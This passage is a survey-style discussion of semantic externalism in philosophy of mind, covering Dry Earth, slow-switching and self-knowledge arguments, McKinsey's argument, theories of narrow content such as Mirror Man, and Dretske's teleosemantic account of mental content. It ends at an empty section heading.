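Paul Boghossian's objection concerns words for things that don't exist. The inhabitants of his Dry Earth are our duplicates, but where we have water, they have only the illusion of a clear liquid. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), the lakes and taps contain holograms. The people there say "water is wet" just as we do, and an externalist has to say what they believe.

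The externalist can't easily reply that the people on Dry Earth have beliefs about H₂O, since they have had no more contact with it than Oscar₂ has. She could say that they have no concept at all and only seem to be thinking, but this is hard to accept. Chemists once had detailed views about phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off, and historians can say what those views were even though there is no phlogiston. So she will probably say that they have an empty concept, one that is true of nothing.

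Boghossian argued that this answer leads to an implausible result. An empty concept seems to consist of a description. The concept of a unicorn, for example, might be "horse with a horn". Most externalists think that our concept of water is simple and has no parts, so it is not a description. If both claims are correct, our thoughts differ from those of our Dry Earth duplicates in structure as well as content. But the structure of a thought seems to belong to its vehicle, and duplicates should have the same vehicles.

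Gabriel Segal added a dilemma about empty concepts. If the concept of a unicorn is necessarily empty, then unicorns are as impossible as round squares, which few people believe. If it is empty only because there happen to be no unicorns, then its content must come from a description of unicorns, and it would have the same content in any environment.

Daniel Korman (2006) replied to Segal and also questioned Boghossian's assumption that thoughts can't differ in structure unless something inside the thinkers differs. James Pryor (2007) also replied on behalf of externalists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him in connection with theories that let externalists accept empty concepts. Peter Ludlow went further than most by accepting that the structure of thoughts depends on the environment, though he conceded that this view is uncomfortable.

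Burge can avoid Boghossian's result more simply, because he denies both that concepts like water are descriptions and that such a concept requires the thing to exist. He can say that the people on Dry Earth have a simple concept that is true of nothing. He would then have to explain what gives that concept its content when there were never any samples. An account that relies on samples alone cannot explain this, so Dry Earth reveals a gap in Putnam's explanation of "water". The example does not affect the arthritis case, where the illnesses are real.

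### A move that the thinker doesn't notice

Most people assume that they can know what they are thinking without investigating the world around them. Externalism seems to threaten this assumption. In a case that Burge discussed in 1988 and Boghossian in 1989, someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep, and he never finds out. At first his word "water" still refers to H₂O. Externalists generally agree that after he has spent years drinking XYZ and talking about it with the locals, the word refers to XYZ and his thoughts have changed with it. He notices no change and cannot tell by reflection whether his thoughts are about water or twater, so it seems that he doesn't know what he is thinking.

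Burge accepted that Oscar can't tell the two contents apart by reflection but denied that he is therefore ignorant of what he is thinking. Suppose Oscar judges, "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." To make this judgment, he has to think that water is wet. The thought and the judgment are both about water before the move, and both about twater once his words have changed meaning. A judgment of this kind is therefore self-verifying, because making it is enough to make it true.

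This reply is good but covers very little. It applies only to what Oscar is thinking at that moment, where "thinking" just means having the content in mind. It doesn't show that he knows whether he believes that water is wet, or what he thought about it last week. Boghossian objected that judgments like these are too unusual to serve as a model for self-knowledge in general. Parent (2015), in *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks*, finds that even for current thoughts, replies like Burge's establish less than they seem to. On his view, Oscar can be certain that his judgment is true while its content remains in question. Whether we should then say that he knows *what* he thinks depends on our purposes.

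Other externalists reply that such a move is too far-fetched to matter. A driver can know that a building beside the road is a barn without checking that it isn't a painted front, as long as there are no painted fronts in the area. Similarly, people in no danger of being moved to Twin Earth can know their own thoughts without ruling it out. Ludlow answered that similar switches happen in ordinary life. American and British speakers use "chicory" and "endive" the opposite way round, so an American who settles in London could come to mean a different plant by "chicory" without noticing.

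Ted Warfield pointed out that even if such switches were common, this would show only that some people lack armchair knowledge of their thoughts, not that externalism rules it out for everyone. His logic is sound, but most externalists still concede that nobody can know whether a thought concerns water or twater with the security Descartes claimed. Descartes held that he could know what he was thinking even if a demon deceived him about everything outside his mind.

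### Boghossian's memory argument

Boghossian also tried to show that Oscar didn't know his own thoughts even before the move:

1. If Oscar forgets nothing, then whatever he knew before the move he still knows years later.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. Years later, he does not know that he was thinking that water is wet.
4. So he did not know it at the time either.

Externalists have rejected each of the premises. Anthony Brueckner argued that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. Suppose a woman knows that there is a barn nearby and then drives into a county full of painted barn fronts. She remembers everything, but she may no longer know that there is a barn nearby. The move to Twin Earth could undermine Oscar's knowledge in the same way.

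Ludlow suggested that the contents of memories change along with the environment, so that Oscar stored a thought about water but recalls a thought about twater. He argued that this would be useful, because someone who learned on Earth that people can drown in water needs to believe, on Twin Earth, that they can drown in twater. But it would also make some true memories false. Oscar would remember loving twater as a child, although he had never tasted it. Someone whose memories have changed like this may also have forgotten something.

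Burge answered that memory preserves the contents it stores. When Oscar thinks back to his life on Earth, he still recalls his old thought about water, so he does know what he was thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the idea that the contents of memories change has lost support, and that two of its main defenders, Ludlow and Sven Bernecker, have abandoned it.

Burge's answer requires that Oscar keep his old concept when he acquires the new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* contrasts this with the view that the new concept replaces the old. Oscar would then have two concepts without realizing it, which could spoil his reasoning. Suppose Peter remembers seeing the tenor Pavarotti on Earth and has since heard Twin Pavarotti sing. If he concludes that the man he once saw is the man he heard last night, his reasoning will look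 valid to him, but his two thoughts of "Pavarotti" are about different men. One response, in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, is that Peter tacitly assumes the two are the same person. His mistake would then be factual rather than logical, so it would not call his rationality into question.

In *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, Richardson objects that both sides have overlooked scientific findings about memory, and uses those findings to give a new reply to Boghossian. But the barn example is already enough to refute the first premise of the memory argument.

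### McKinsey's argument

McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, argued that three claims can't all be true:

- Oscar can know from the armchair that he is thinking that water is wet.
- His thinking this necessarily depends on E, some fact about the world outside him.
- Nobody can know E from the armchair.

The meaning of "depends" determines whether the three claims conflict. Kripke argued that nobody could have existed without their actual parents. If so, Oscar's existence depends on his mother's, yet he can know that he exists without being able to deduce that she did. McKinsey agreed that the three claims are compatible if thoughts depend on E only in this way, and he took this to be Burge's defense. But every thought Oscar has depends on his mother in this sense, and nobody would call all his thoughts wide for that reason. So McKinsey concluded that externalists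 must mean something stronger, namely that Oscar could deduce E from the fact that he is thinking that water is wet, using only further premises that he can know without empirical investigation.

In that case, Oscar can argue as follows:

1. I am thinking that water is wet.
2. If I am thinking that water is wet, then E.
3. So E.

Oscar knows both premises without investigating the world, so he can know the conclusion in the same way. If E is the existence of water, he could therefore find out that water exists without looking, which is absurd. McKinsey distinguished this from a bad argument, on which Oscar would have to know E *before* he could know what he was thinking. That argument is bad because people can know something without first knowing everything that follows from it.

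The best reply is to deny that Oscar can know the second premise from the armchair. Brueckner observed that in the Twin Earth cases, contact with water is enough for thoughts about water and contact with XYZ is not. Neither case shows that contact with water is necessary for such thoughts. Burge had already suggested that a solitary thinker on a planet without water might acquire the concept of water by theorizing about H₂O.

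Jessica Brown and Boghossian therefore weakened E to the claim that either water or a community with the concept exists or has existed. They also limited the argument to people who, unlike Burge's solitary theorist, have no views about chemistry. It would still be strange to learn the weaker claim by reflection alone. But to do so, Oscar would have to know by reflection that there is no other way to acquire the concept, and nobody has shown that he can.

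This leaves more than the trivial kind of dependence, though McKinsey would say otherwise. Thoughts about water may depend on something specific to water, in a way that thoughts about cheese don't, even if we could discover this only by investigation. And externalism itself requires only that some duplicates differ in what they think. It doesn't follow that any of them can deduce what their surroundings are like. The argument is more troubling for philosophers such as Evans and McDowell, who hold that certain thoughts can't exist without their objects, if they also think we can know this by reflection alone.

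Martin Davies and Crispin Wright accept both of Oscar's premises but deny that his reasoning could give him a new reason to believe in water. They argue that an externalist who grants that Oscar is thinking about water has already assumed that water exists, so the argument resembles one that assumes its own conclusion. McKinsey later replied that his objection doesn't require Oscar to gain a new reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* records. Wright also holds that people are normally entitled to assume without any evidence that water exists, but an entitlement to believe in water without looking is close to what seemed absurd in the first place.

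A few externalists accept more of McKinsey's reasoning. Sarah Sawyer allows that Oscar can gain some reason from the armchair to believe that water exists, but she thinks it is too weak to answer a skeptic. Pierre Jacob would rather give up traditional claims about introspection than externalism, which he finds more plausible than any of them. McKinsey also came to doubt that people have armchair knowledge of their thoughts.

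## Whether some content is still fixed from the inside

Many philosophers accept that Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ think about different liquids but still believe that their thoughts have something in common. When either man is thirsty, he says "I'd like some water", walks to the tap and fills a glass. It would be odd if the explanations of these matching movements shared nothing. If some shared content explains what both men do, and every duplicate of them must have it too, then that content is narrow.

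The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this position moderate internalism, because it allows one belief to have both a wide and a narrow content. Burge and Robert Stalnaker doubt that any useful narrow content exists. Crane, Bach and Segal think that ordinary content is already narrow, so we don't need a special notion of narrow content.

### The causal argument

In 1987 Fodor argued for narrow content from the way thoughts cause behavior. His argument runs roughly as follows:

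1. A person's thoughts cause his behavior, and they do so because of their content.
2. What a thing has the power to cause depends only on its intrinsic properties, so duplicates have the same causal powers.
3. Duplicates can differ in wide content.
4. So wide content is not what gives thoughts their power to cause behavior.
5. So thoughts must also have narrow content.

One reason to accept the second premise is that causes act locally. The liquid in a lake can affect what Oscar₁ does only by first affecting his body. Another reason is that we compare powers under the same conditions. An astronaut who lifts a hundred-kilogram weight on the Moon isn't thereby stronger than someone who can't lift it on Earth. Similarly, Oscar₁ gets H₂O from his tap and Oscar₂ gets XYZ from his, but either would get the other's liquid at the other's tap.

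The worry about wide content can be illustrated with a vending machine, which reacts to a coin's size and weight. The coin is money because of facts about a state and its laws, but a worthless disc of the same size and weight would work just as well. If having a wide content is like being money, it makes no difference to what anybody does. One could accept this and say that the vehicle alone causes behavior, and that content of any kind has no effect. Fodor's first premise rules this out, and the premise is hard to give up because we constantly explain what people do by what they believe.

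Externalists have usually attacked the second premise. Burge replied that causes can act locally even if scientists classify them by their relations to other things. He compared a heart with a similar organ whose function is to pump waste. A surgeon might be able to replace one with the other, but a biologist could still reasonably count them as different organs, because we normally judge an organ's powers by its usual environment. Burge also claimed that David Marr's theory of vision, a leading scientific theory, classifies visual states partly by what is outside the perceiver. Segal disputed this reading of Marr, as did Egan (1991) in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*.

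By 1991 Fodor had weakened the premise, granting that some extrinsic properties affect a thing's causal powers. Being a planet does, but being in a universe where a certain coin landed heads does not. To separate such cases, he proposed, roughly, that an extrinsic property is causally irrelevant to any outcome it is logically connected to. Suppose someone says that Oscar₁ reaches for water, and not for twater, because his thoughts are about water. His movement counts as reaching *for water* only because of what he was thinking about, so on Fodor's view the explanation is true by definition and doesn't describe a causal power.

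Lynne Rudder Baker objected that this reasoning either fails to exclude wide content or excludes every relational property from scientific classification, including those Fodor wanted to keep. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) argues that Fodor interpreted his condition inconsistently, and that no consistent interpretation gives the result he claimed. By 1995 Fodor no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology. Brook and Stainton, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, thought he had underrated its appeal, since we seem to keep the same mental contents whatever causal environment we are in.

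### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske's reply to arguments like Fodor's begins by asking what an explanation of behavior explains. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the question with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, which sets the process going. But it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater instead of the washing machine. It does that because somebody once wired it to the heater, and Dretske calls this the structuring cause. Dretske's example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

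A dog might run to the front door whenever it hears a key in the lock. The sound produces a state C in the dog's brain, and C produces the running, M. Neuroscience can explain how the legs move by C and the events that follow it. Dretske wanted to explain why C leads to M at all. In the past, C occurred only when the dog's owner was at the door, and the dog was greeted when it ran there. In Dretske's terms, C *indicated* that the owner was there, and it came to control the running because of what it indicated. C thereby acquired the function of indicating the owner's presence, and for Dretske that function gives C its content.

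If this is right, Fodor's argument does not show that the intrinsic causes of a movement are enough to explain behavior. The same kind of brain state may trigger the same movement in both Oscars, but it controls the hand in Oscar₁ because it once indicated H₂O, and in Oscar₂ because it once indicated XYZ. The difference in wide content is then a difference in the structuring cause, and the causes inside the body can be exactly alike.

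Ludwig made three objections. We could explain someone's behavior by his reasons even if we were convinced that he had existed for only five minutes, so we can't be asking how he learned to behave that way. A belief also doesn't control any one movement. If I believe that you have insulted me, I might hit you, insult you back or do nothing, depending on what else I think and want. And on Dretske's account, C gets its content, the function of indicating the owner, only after it has begun to cause the running, so having that content can't explain why it began to.

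The last objection is hard to answer. A defender of Dretske might say that the content at least points us to the earlier indication, which is the actual explanation. Ludwig found this implausible, and asked why we wouldn't then just mention the earlier indication. But the objection doesn't help Fodor much, because the earlier indication was itself a relation between the dog's brain and something outside it. To explain why an inner state came to control a movement, we still have to look beyond the body, whether or not we call what we find there "content".

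### Pierre and the two Londons

Narrow content has also seemed necessary to explain why some people with contradictory beliefs are not irrational. In a case of Kripke's, Pierre, a Frenchman, grows up believing what he expresses by "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). He later moves to London, learns English by living there, and comes to accept "London is not pretty". He never realizes that Londres and London are the same city. In terms of wide content, he believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't, but he couldn't discover the contradiction by reflection alone. A natural explanation is that the two beliefs have different narrow contents, which don't contradict each other.

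Kripke offered no solution to the puzzle and didn't discuss narrow content. Stalnaker agreed that we must distinguish the world as Pierre sees it from the content of the English sentence "London is pretty". But he denied that the world as Pierre sees it must be narrow, since Pierre's surroundings and the people he learned from may help determine how he sees it. Stalnaker seems right. Pierre is one man with two beliefs, and his case shows only that "that"-clauses leave out some of how he thinks. To show that the omitted part is narrow, we would have to compare him with a duplicate.

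### Fodor's functions from contexts to contents

The simplest candidate for what the two Oscars share is a description, such as "the clear, odorless liquid that fills the lakes around here". But "liquid" and "lake" may also have wide contents. We could replace these words with further descriptions, but those may contain wide words too, and nobody knows whether the process would end with enough narrow words.

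Fodor, following Stephen White, defined narrow content by what it is supposed to do. It is a function, in the mathematical sense, that takes a context and gives a wide content. The word "I" offers a model, since a single rule yields a different person for each twin. Similarly, the twins share a function f for "water is wet":

- f(Earth) = that H₂O is wet
- f(Twin Earth) = that XYZ is wet

The context must include the past, because twins who had just swapped planets would each still think about the liquid on their old planet. White therefore distinguished the context in which a person acquired a concept from the context in which they use it, and both help determine the wide content.

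Fodor saw that such functions may not count as content. Suppose both Oscars think "Lake Superior is full of water", and the lake is full of XYZ. Oscar₁'s thought is false and Oscar₂'s is true, so the function they share can't by itself determine what would make the thought true. Block had raised a similar doubt about the proposal that narrow content is a thought's role in reasoning, asking "is narrow content really content?" Fodor's functions also can't be stated in ordinary language, because the words we would use have wide contents. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich quotes Fodor as calling his own view, in a certain sense, a "no content" account of narrow content.

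Stich objected that this way of sorting mental states is also too coarse for a serious scientific psychology. Fodor's definition is also too permissive, because any function from contexts to contents satisfies it. One such function gives "water is wet" on Earth and "dogs have fur" on Twin Earth, but no human thought works like that. We want to know how a mind carries out the right function, and the definition doesn't explain this.

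### The two-dimensional account

David Chalmers and Frank Jackson, along with Lewis, developed an account on which narrow content does have truth conditions. It considers a thought at possible worlds in two different ways. Treat Earth and Twin Earth as two ways that our own planet might have turned out, and take the thought "there is water in the lakes":

| If the thinker's own world is like | Truth of the thought at an Earth-like world | Truth of the thought at a Twin Earth-like world |
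|---|---|---|
| Earth, with H₂O in the lakes | **True** | False |
| Twin Earth, with XYZ in the lakes | False | **True** |

Each row gives a wide content, in which "water" keeps the reference it has in the thinker's own world. The diagonal, in bold, gives the narrow content. It shows whether the thought is true in each world if that world turns out to be the thinker's own. Both Oscars should say that if the liquid in their lakes turns out to be XYZ, there is still water in the lakes.

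The thought "water is H₂O" is true at both worlds in the Earth row and false at both in the Twin Earth row, so its diagonal is true at Earth and false at Twin Earth. This shows why people had to discover that water is H₂O even though, as Kripke and Putnam held, it couldn't have been anything else.

A thought such as "I am in the kitchen" may be true for one person in a possible world and false for another, so the world alone doesn't determine whether the thought is true. Lewis and others therefore used centered worlds, which are possible worlds with a person and a time marked in them. The narrow content of a thought divides centered worlds into those where the thought is true and those where it isn't. The narrow content of the single word "water" is a function that gives H₂O for a world centered on Oscar₁ and XYZ for one centered on Oscar₂.

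Block and Stalnaker asked which worlds we should use to construct the diagonal. If we use every world where someone has the same mental sentence, we include worlds where that sentence means that dogs have fur. If we use only worlds where it means that H₂O is wet, we exclude Oscar₂. If we use only worlds where it has the same narrow content, we presuppose the narrow content we were trying to identify.

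Chalmers avoids this problem by asking what a thinker could conclude, by reasoning alone, if she were given a full description of a world and supposed that it was her own. The thought doesn't have to exist in that world. His method also gives better results for some other thoughts. For example, "Someone is thinking" should be false at a world without thinkers, but the diagonal method can't evaluate it there because that world doesn't contain the thought.

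Chalmers's method requires a description that doesn't use words like "water", because using them would already assume an answer. Critics, including Laura Schroeter, Scott Soames and Sarah Sawyer, doubt that such a vocabulary exists. In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers replies that Putnam's argument works for names and words for natural kinds but apparently not for "zero", "and", "friend" or "cause", at least when speakers aren't deferring to others. He is probably right that nobody has produced a convincing Twin Earth case for "zero", but that doesn't settle whether words like these are enough to describe a whole world.

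If Justin Fisher's argument works, even the meaning of "zero" depends partly on things outside the head. He imagines a species, the pulselings, whose brains have evolved to work with pulses of cosmic rays that arrive every hundredth of a second, and another species whose brains work only without the pulses. For a moment, a member of each could have exactly the same brain state while one is driving a car and the other is playing the saxophone, and it is hard to believe that they are thinking the same things.

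Chalmers accepts that this refutes internalism about exact physical duplicates. He retreats to *dispositional internalism*, which also requires duplicates to match in how each inner state tends to lead to the next. On this view, the surroundings can affect what someone thinks only by changing these tendencies, so what is in distant lakes and what happened long ago make no further difference. The concession is fairly small, since the twins on Earth and Twin Earth do match in these tendencies.

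### Content that comes from experience

Brian Loar, Terence Horgan and John Tienson look for narrow content in experience. Philosophers had often treated how a state feels and what it represents as separate matters. Horgan and Tienson argued that how a state feels settles part of what it represents:

1. Many mental states have a kind of content that depends on phenomenal character alone.
2. Phenomenal character depends only on what is inside the thinker.
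3. So many mental states have a kind of content that depends only on what is inside the thinker.

To support both premises, they and George Graham imagined aliens building an exact copy of someone's brain and connecting it to a computer that keeps the two brains alike for a long time. It seems plausible that the copy would have the same experiences as the original, and that these would present a world to it in much the same way.

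Loar, in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, defends this idea while agreeing with Burge that relations to the outside world determine what our thoughts refer to. He distinguishes referring to something from *purporting* to refer to it. Someone who hallucinates a beast and thinks "that horrifying animal" isn't referring to any animal, but her thought is directed as if there were one. An externalist will answer that the thought still depends on a successful reference, because "animal" refers to a real kind. Loar denies that directedness requires any successful reference. He thinks an isolated brain could have thoughts directed in the same way as ours even if none of its concepts referred to the properties that ours do.

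Loar admits that being able to imagine the isolated brain's thoughts doesn't prove that it would have them. He uses the case to argue that the idea makes sense. Phenomenal externalists reject the second premise. Even if both premises are true of perception, little may follow about belief, because it is far from obvious that believing interest rates will fall feels like anything. Horgan, Tienson and Graham answer that beliefs and desires have a phenomenal character of their own.

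Loar also accepts that the content he describes doesn't consist in truth conditions, so we can ask, as with Fodor's functions, whether it should count as content. Loar has a fuller answer, because his content is meant to capture how things seem to the thinker, which a function from contexts to contents does not. It is reasonable to call that "content", though it may not help anyone who wanted narrow content to determine when a thought is true.

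### Mirror Man

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argued against narrow content in general in their book *Narrow Content* (2018). They wanted to show that every version of internalism is either false or "pointless", as Bourget and Mendelovici report in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?* (2021). Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne hold that useful content must at least give each thought its actual truth value, once we add the circumstances in which the thought occurs.

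Those circumstances must include who is thinking, because duplicates in identical offices can both think "I am in room 250" when only one of them is right. They must also include the time, because if a woman's inner life repeats itself exactly, the same thought can be true on one occasion and false on the next. Circumstances that specify a thinker and a time as well as a world are called centered worlds. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne designed the Mirror Man case to show that these aren't enough either.

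The left and right halves of Mirror Man's body and brain are mirror images of each other. A man called Kit is standing on his left, and a perfect wax copy of Kit is on his right. With one hemisphere he thinks "Kit is human" about the man. At the same moment, he thinks "Kit is human" about the waxwork with the other hemisphere. The argument is then:

1. If content is narrow, thoughts that play exactly matching roles in duplicates have the same content.
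2. Mirror Man is a duplicate of himself with left and right exchanged, and the exchange matches each "Kit" thought with the other. So the two thoughts have the same narrow content.
3. They occur in the same world, in the same person and at the same time. So if narrow contents are true or false at centered worlds, the two thoughts are both true or both false.
4. But one is true and the other is false.
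5. So no narrow content of this kind gives both thoughts the right truth value.

Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, calls Mirror Man a "formidable stumbling-block" for internalists. Some have answered, as Anandi Hattiangadi does, that the two hemispheres are really two thinkers. Others have answered that the left and right halves differ as a left glove differs from a right one. These answers are probably not enough, because Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples that don't depend on hemispheres or on left and right, including a spherical thinker who looks the same when rotated. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five interpretations of the original case and argues that it doesn't refute internalism on any of them.

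An internalist could also assign content to a thinker's whole view of the world instead of to each thought separately. In a reply to Alex Byrne, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne conceded that Mirror Man would not undermine one version of this proposal, though they expected other problems. Byrne does not defend narrow content, however. In *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content* (2020), he argues that the case against internalism is stronger in a more traditional framework than theirs.

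Chalmers, in a review of *Narrow Content*, accepts the argument against ordinary centered worlds but draws a different conclusion about internalism. He concludes that content depends on *which* particular things are involved as well as on what they are like, and that these things may be inside the thinker. He imagines Mirror Man in a symmetrical galaxy with two matching people, Kit₁ and Kit₂. Someone outside the galaxy is observing Kit₁, and nobody is observing Kit₂. Mirror Man thinks that Kit₁ is being observed and that Kit₂ is being observed, so one thought is true and the other false, despite the symmetry. By the same reasoning, no useful content would depend only on what the galaxy is like. But the two thoughts differ in content just because they are about two different people, both of whom are inside the galaxy.

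Chalmers had already reached a similar view because of David Austin's case of someone who sees two matching red dots and thinks "that is red" about each, but is right about only one. He marks particular thoughts or experiences in a centered world, along with the person and the time. One of Mirror Man's thoughts might have the content that the cause of *this* use of "Kit" is human, where "this" refers to a particular event in his left hemisphere. The other thought would concern an event in his right hemisphere, and neither content depends on anything outside him.

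Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne object that such contents are too fine-grained. "Derek Parfit is popular if and only if Derek Parfit is popular" ought to be knowable without any evidence. But if each use of the name refers to the cause of that use, the two uses could refer to different men. Chalmers suggests grouping uses into types, like repeated occurrences of one word in a mental language. Both uses of "Derek Parfit" would then belong to one type, while Mirror Man's two uses of "Kit" would belong to different types.

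This is a good defense of the claim that content can depend entirely on what is inside a thinker, but it gives up narrow content as philosophers usually define it. Oscar₂ can't have a thought about an event in Oscar₁'s brain, so duplicates no longer share all their contents. If we define externalism by whether duplicates can differ, Chalmers counts as an externalist, even though he doesn't think the environment helps fix these contents. The usual definition misclassifies him, as it also misclassifies a view in the case of Farkas's meningitis patients.

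### What the duplicates would share

Suppose Oscar₁, Oscar₂ and a duplicate on Dry Earth each look at what seems to be a glass of water and think "that will quench my thirst." On Fodor's proposal, their thoughts share a function but differ in content because they acquired their concepts in different places. On the original two-dimensional account, their thoughts share a condition on the world, roughly that something in front of the thinker will relieve his thirst. The Oscars' thoughts meet this condition, but the thought on Dry Earth doesn't, because the glass there is empty. On Chalmers's revised account, the contents of their thoughts have the same form, but each is about the thinker's own experience. Loar would say that their thoughts seem to be directed at a glass in the same way, even if there is nothing in it.

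The proposals also differ over a duplicate that came into existence a moment ago. Fodor's function yields wide content only given a context in which the thinker acquired his concepts. This duplicate has never acquired any, so it might have the function but no wide content. For Chalmers, the duplicate has the same inner content as the original despite having no past, provided its present states tend to lead to one another as the original's do. Loar, Horgan and Tienson would also give it the same inner content, because on their view its experiences would be the same as the original's.

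## How a history of selection or learning gives a state content

Fodor's functions and Davidson's story of the exchanged twins both presuppose that how a thinker acquired a concept affects its content. The philosophers who have tried to explain why began with a different problem, that of how a physical state can be mistaken about anything. They wanted to say what gives a brain state its content without using notions such as meaning or belief, because that would assume what they were trying to explain.

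The simple causal theory, on which a mental state represents whatever causes it, leaves no room for error, because anything that causes the state is part of its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who has a brain state that cats cause. One evening a small fox causes the same state, and we want to say that she wrongly believes there is a cat. But on the simple causal theory, the state represents a cat or a small fox, so she is right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

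### Information that can't be false

Dretske's first theory, from 1981, used information in place of causation. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it as follows, where k is whatever the receiver already knows:

- A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F, given r and k, is 1, while its probability given k alone is less than 1.

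For Dretske, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if the probability that there is some, given the reading, is 1. He had three reasons for not accepting a lower probability, such as 0.9. First, a signal might make it 0.91 probable that a thing is square and 0.91 probable that it is red, but less than 0.9 probable that it is both. The signal would then carry each piece of information but not the two together. Second, information would get lost in copying. If each copy makes the state of its original 0.91 probable, a copy of a copy might make the state of the first original only about 0.83 probable. Third, information should be enough for knowledge, and someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red.

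Because knowledge already has content, Dretske later dropped k and relied on background conditions, such as the gauge's wiring being intact. He called the resulting relation indication, and it can depend on local facts. In his example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells in that neighborhood. If people started making the buttons out of nuts and squirrels began to press them, a ring would no longer indicate that someone was there.

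Under this definition, a signal carries the information that F only if the probability of F given the signal is 1. F is then the case whenever the signal occurs, so a signal can't carry false information. When a gauge sticks at half full and the tank is empty, its reading carries no information about the fuel. But a driver who looks at the gauge can falsely believe that there is fuel, so the content of her belief can't be the information that the belief carries.

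The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives two reasons why it is not enough to define a state's content as whatever causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light and close range. Even in good light, a dog affects the brain only by producing an image on the retina, so the state might represent the image rather than the dog. It is also unclear why a state should represent the same thing at dusk as it does in good light.

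### What a state is for

Dretske's solution was that a system represents F if and only if it has the function of indicating F. Things often fail to perform their functions. Feser (2010) gives the example of a faulty doorbell. We take its ringing to mean that someone has pushed the button, even when nobody has, because its function is to indicate that someone has. The function requirement also means that a system doesn't represent everything it indicates. McIntyre (1999), in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, points out that a thermometer's long run of readings below freezing may indicate that sweater sales will rise, but the thermometer doesn't represent sweater sales, because nobody made it for that purpose.

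The doorbell and the thermometer get their functions from people, who already have minds. To explain minds, Dretske needed functions that don't come from anyone's intentions, and biology seems to supply them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is their function. On the most popular account, this is because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which explains why there are hearts today. This kind of function is called a selected function, and theories that explain content by functions are called teleosemantic.

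These theories appeal to history because a thing must be able to keep its function after losing the ability to perform it. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete the hormone melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we say the gland is failing. If its function were limited to what it can do now, the damage would have removed the function, and the gland would not count as failing. Similarly, a brain state can have the function of indicating cats even when it doesn't indicate them. On these theories, Swampman, who has no ancestors and has learned nothing, has no selected functions and therefore no mental content. Fodor tried to allow for error without history, using a relation between causal laws that he called asymmetric dependence.

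The selectionist account clearly explains why a part can have a function it can't perform. There are other theories of biological function, and some philosophers say a damaged gland fails only in the sense that it is unlike most glands.

### The magnetic bacteria

Dretske tested his idea on an organism so simple that there is little else to appeal to. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, and can't survive in water that is rich in oxygen. The example goes like this:

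1. In the northern hemisphere, the magnetosomes pull the bacteria toward magnetic north, which also takes them down, away from the surface and into sediment with little oxygen.
2. Ancestral bacteria survived because their magnetosomes had this effect. So it is plausible that the magnetosomes have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen.
3. Someone holds a bar magnet nearby, and the bacteria follow it up to the surface and die. There was no oxygen-free water in the direction in which their magnetosomes pointed, so it seems that they misrepresented where it was.
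4. But we could equally say that the magnetosomes have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. The bar magnet really did change that direction, and the magnetosomes indicated it correctly. On this description the bacteria made no mistake, and died because the field was misleading.

Ancestral bacteria found the sediment by following the field, so natural selection favored following the field and finding the sediment together. Dretske concluded that this was not a clear case of error.

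We could accept that bacteria never make mistakes, but the same difficulty affects human vision. A woman who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object, not the light coming from it, although her visual system detects the chair only by detecting the light. Giving the organism another sense doesn't solve the problem. If the bacteria could also detect oxygen-free water by its darkness, one could still say that they represent "magnetic north or dim light" rather than oxygen-free water.

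Dretske argued in 1986 that only a creature that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing can have states with definite content. A dog might first learn to recognize its owner's arrival by the sound of a key, then by footsteps and later by the noise of a particular car. Because the dog can keep adding cues, there is no fixed list of them for its inner state to represent, so the state represents what they have in common, which is the owner. Barry Loewer objected that each creature's list is complete by the time it dies. Dretske could reply that what matters is which cues the dog *could* have learned, but Loewer was unsure whether this works. The proposal also seems to imply that an animal can't misperceive anything with its innate senses. By 1988 Dretske appears to have required learning only for content that explains behavior, which left him without an answer for innate senses.

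Dretske's strict definition of indication raises another problem. Natural selection can favor a state for indicating F only if states of that type did indicate F, which on his definition means that they never occurred without F during the period of selection. Fodor doubted that this often happens. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thinks parts of it point toward a better theory.

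Even with a looser definition, the theory implies that a state can misrepresent something only if states of its type once represented it correctly. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, objects that some of our experiences may always have been wrong. For example, objects may have no colors of the kind our experiences present. In that case, no state can have acquired the function of indicating such colors. A defender of Dretske would have to say that color experiences represent something objects do have, such as a way of reflecting light. That is a respectable view of color, but it is odd for a theory of content to require it.

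### Systemic and acquired functions

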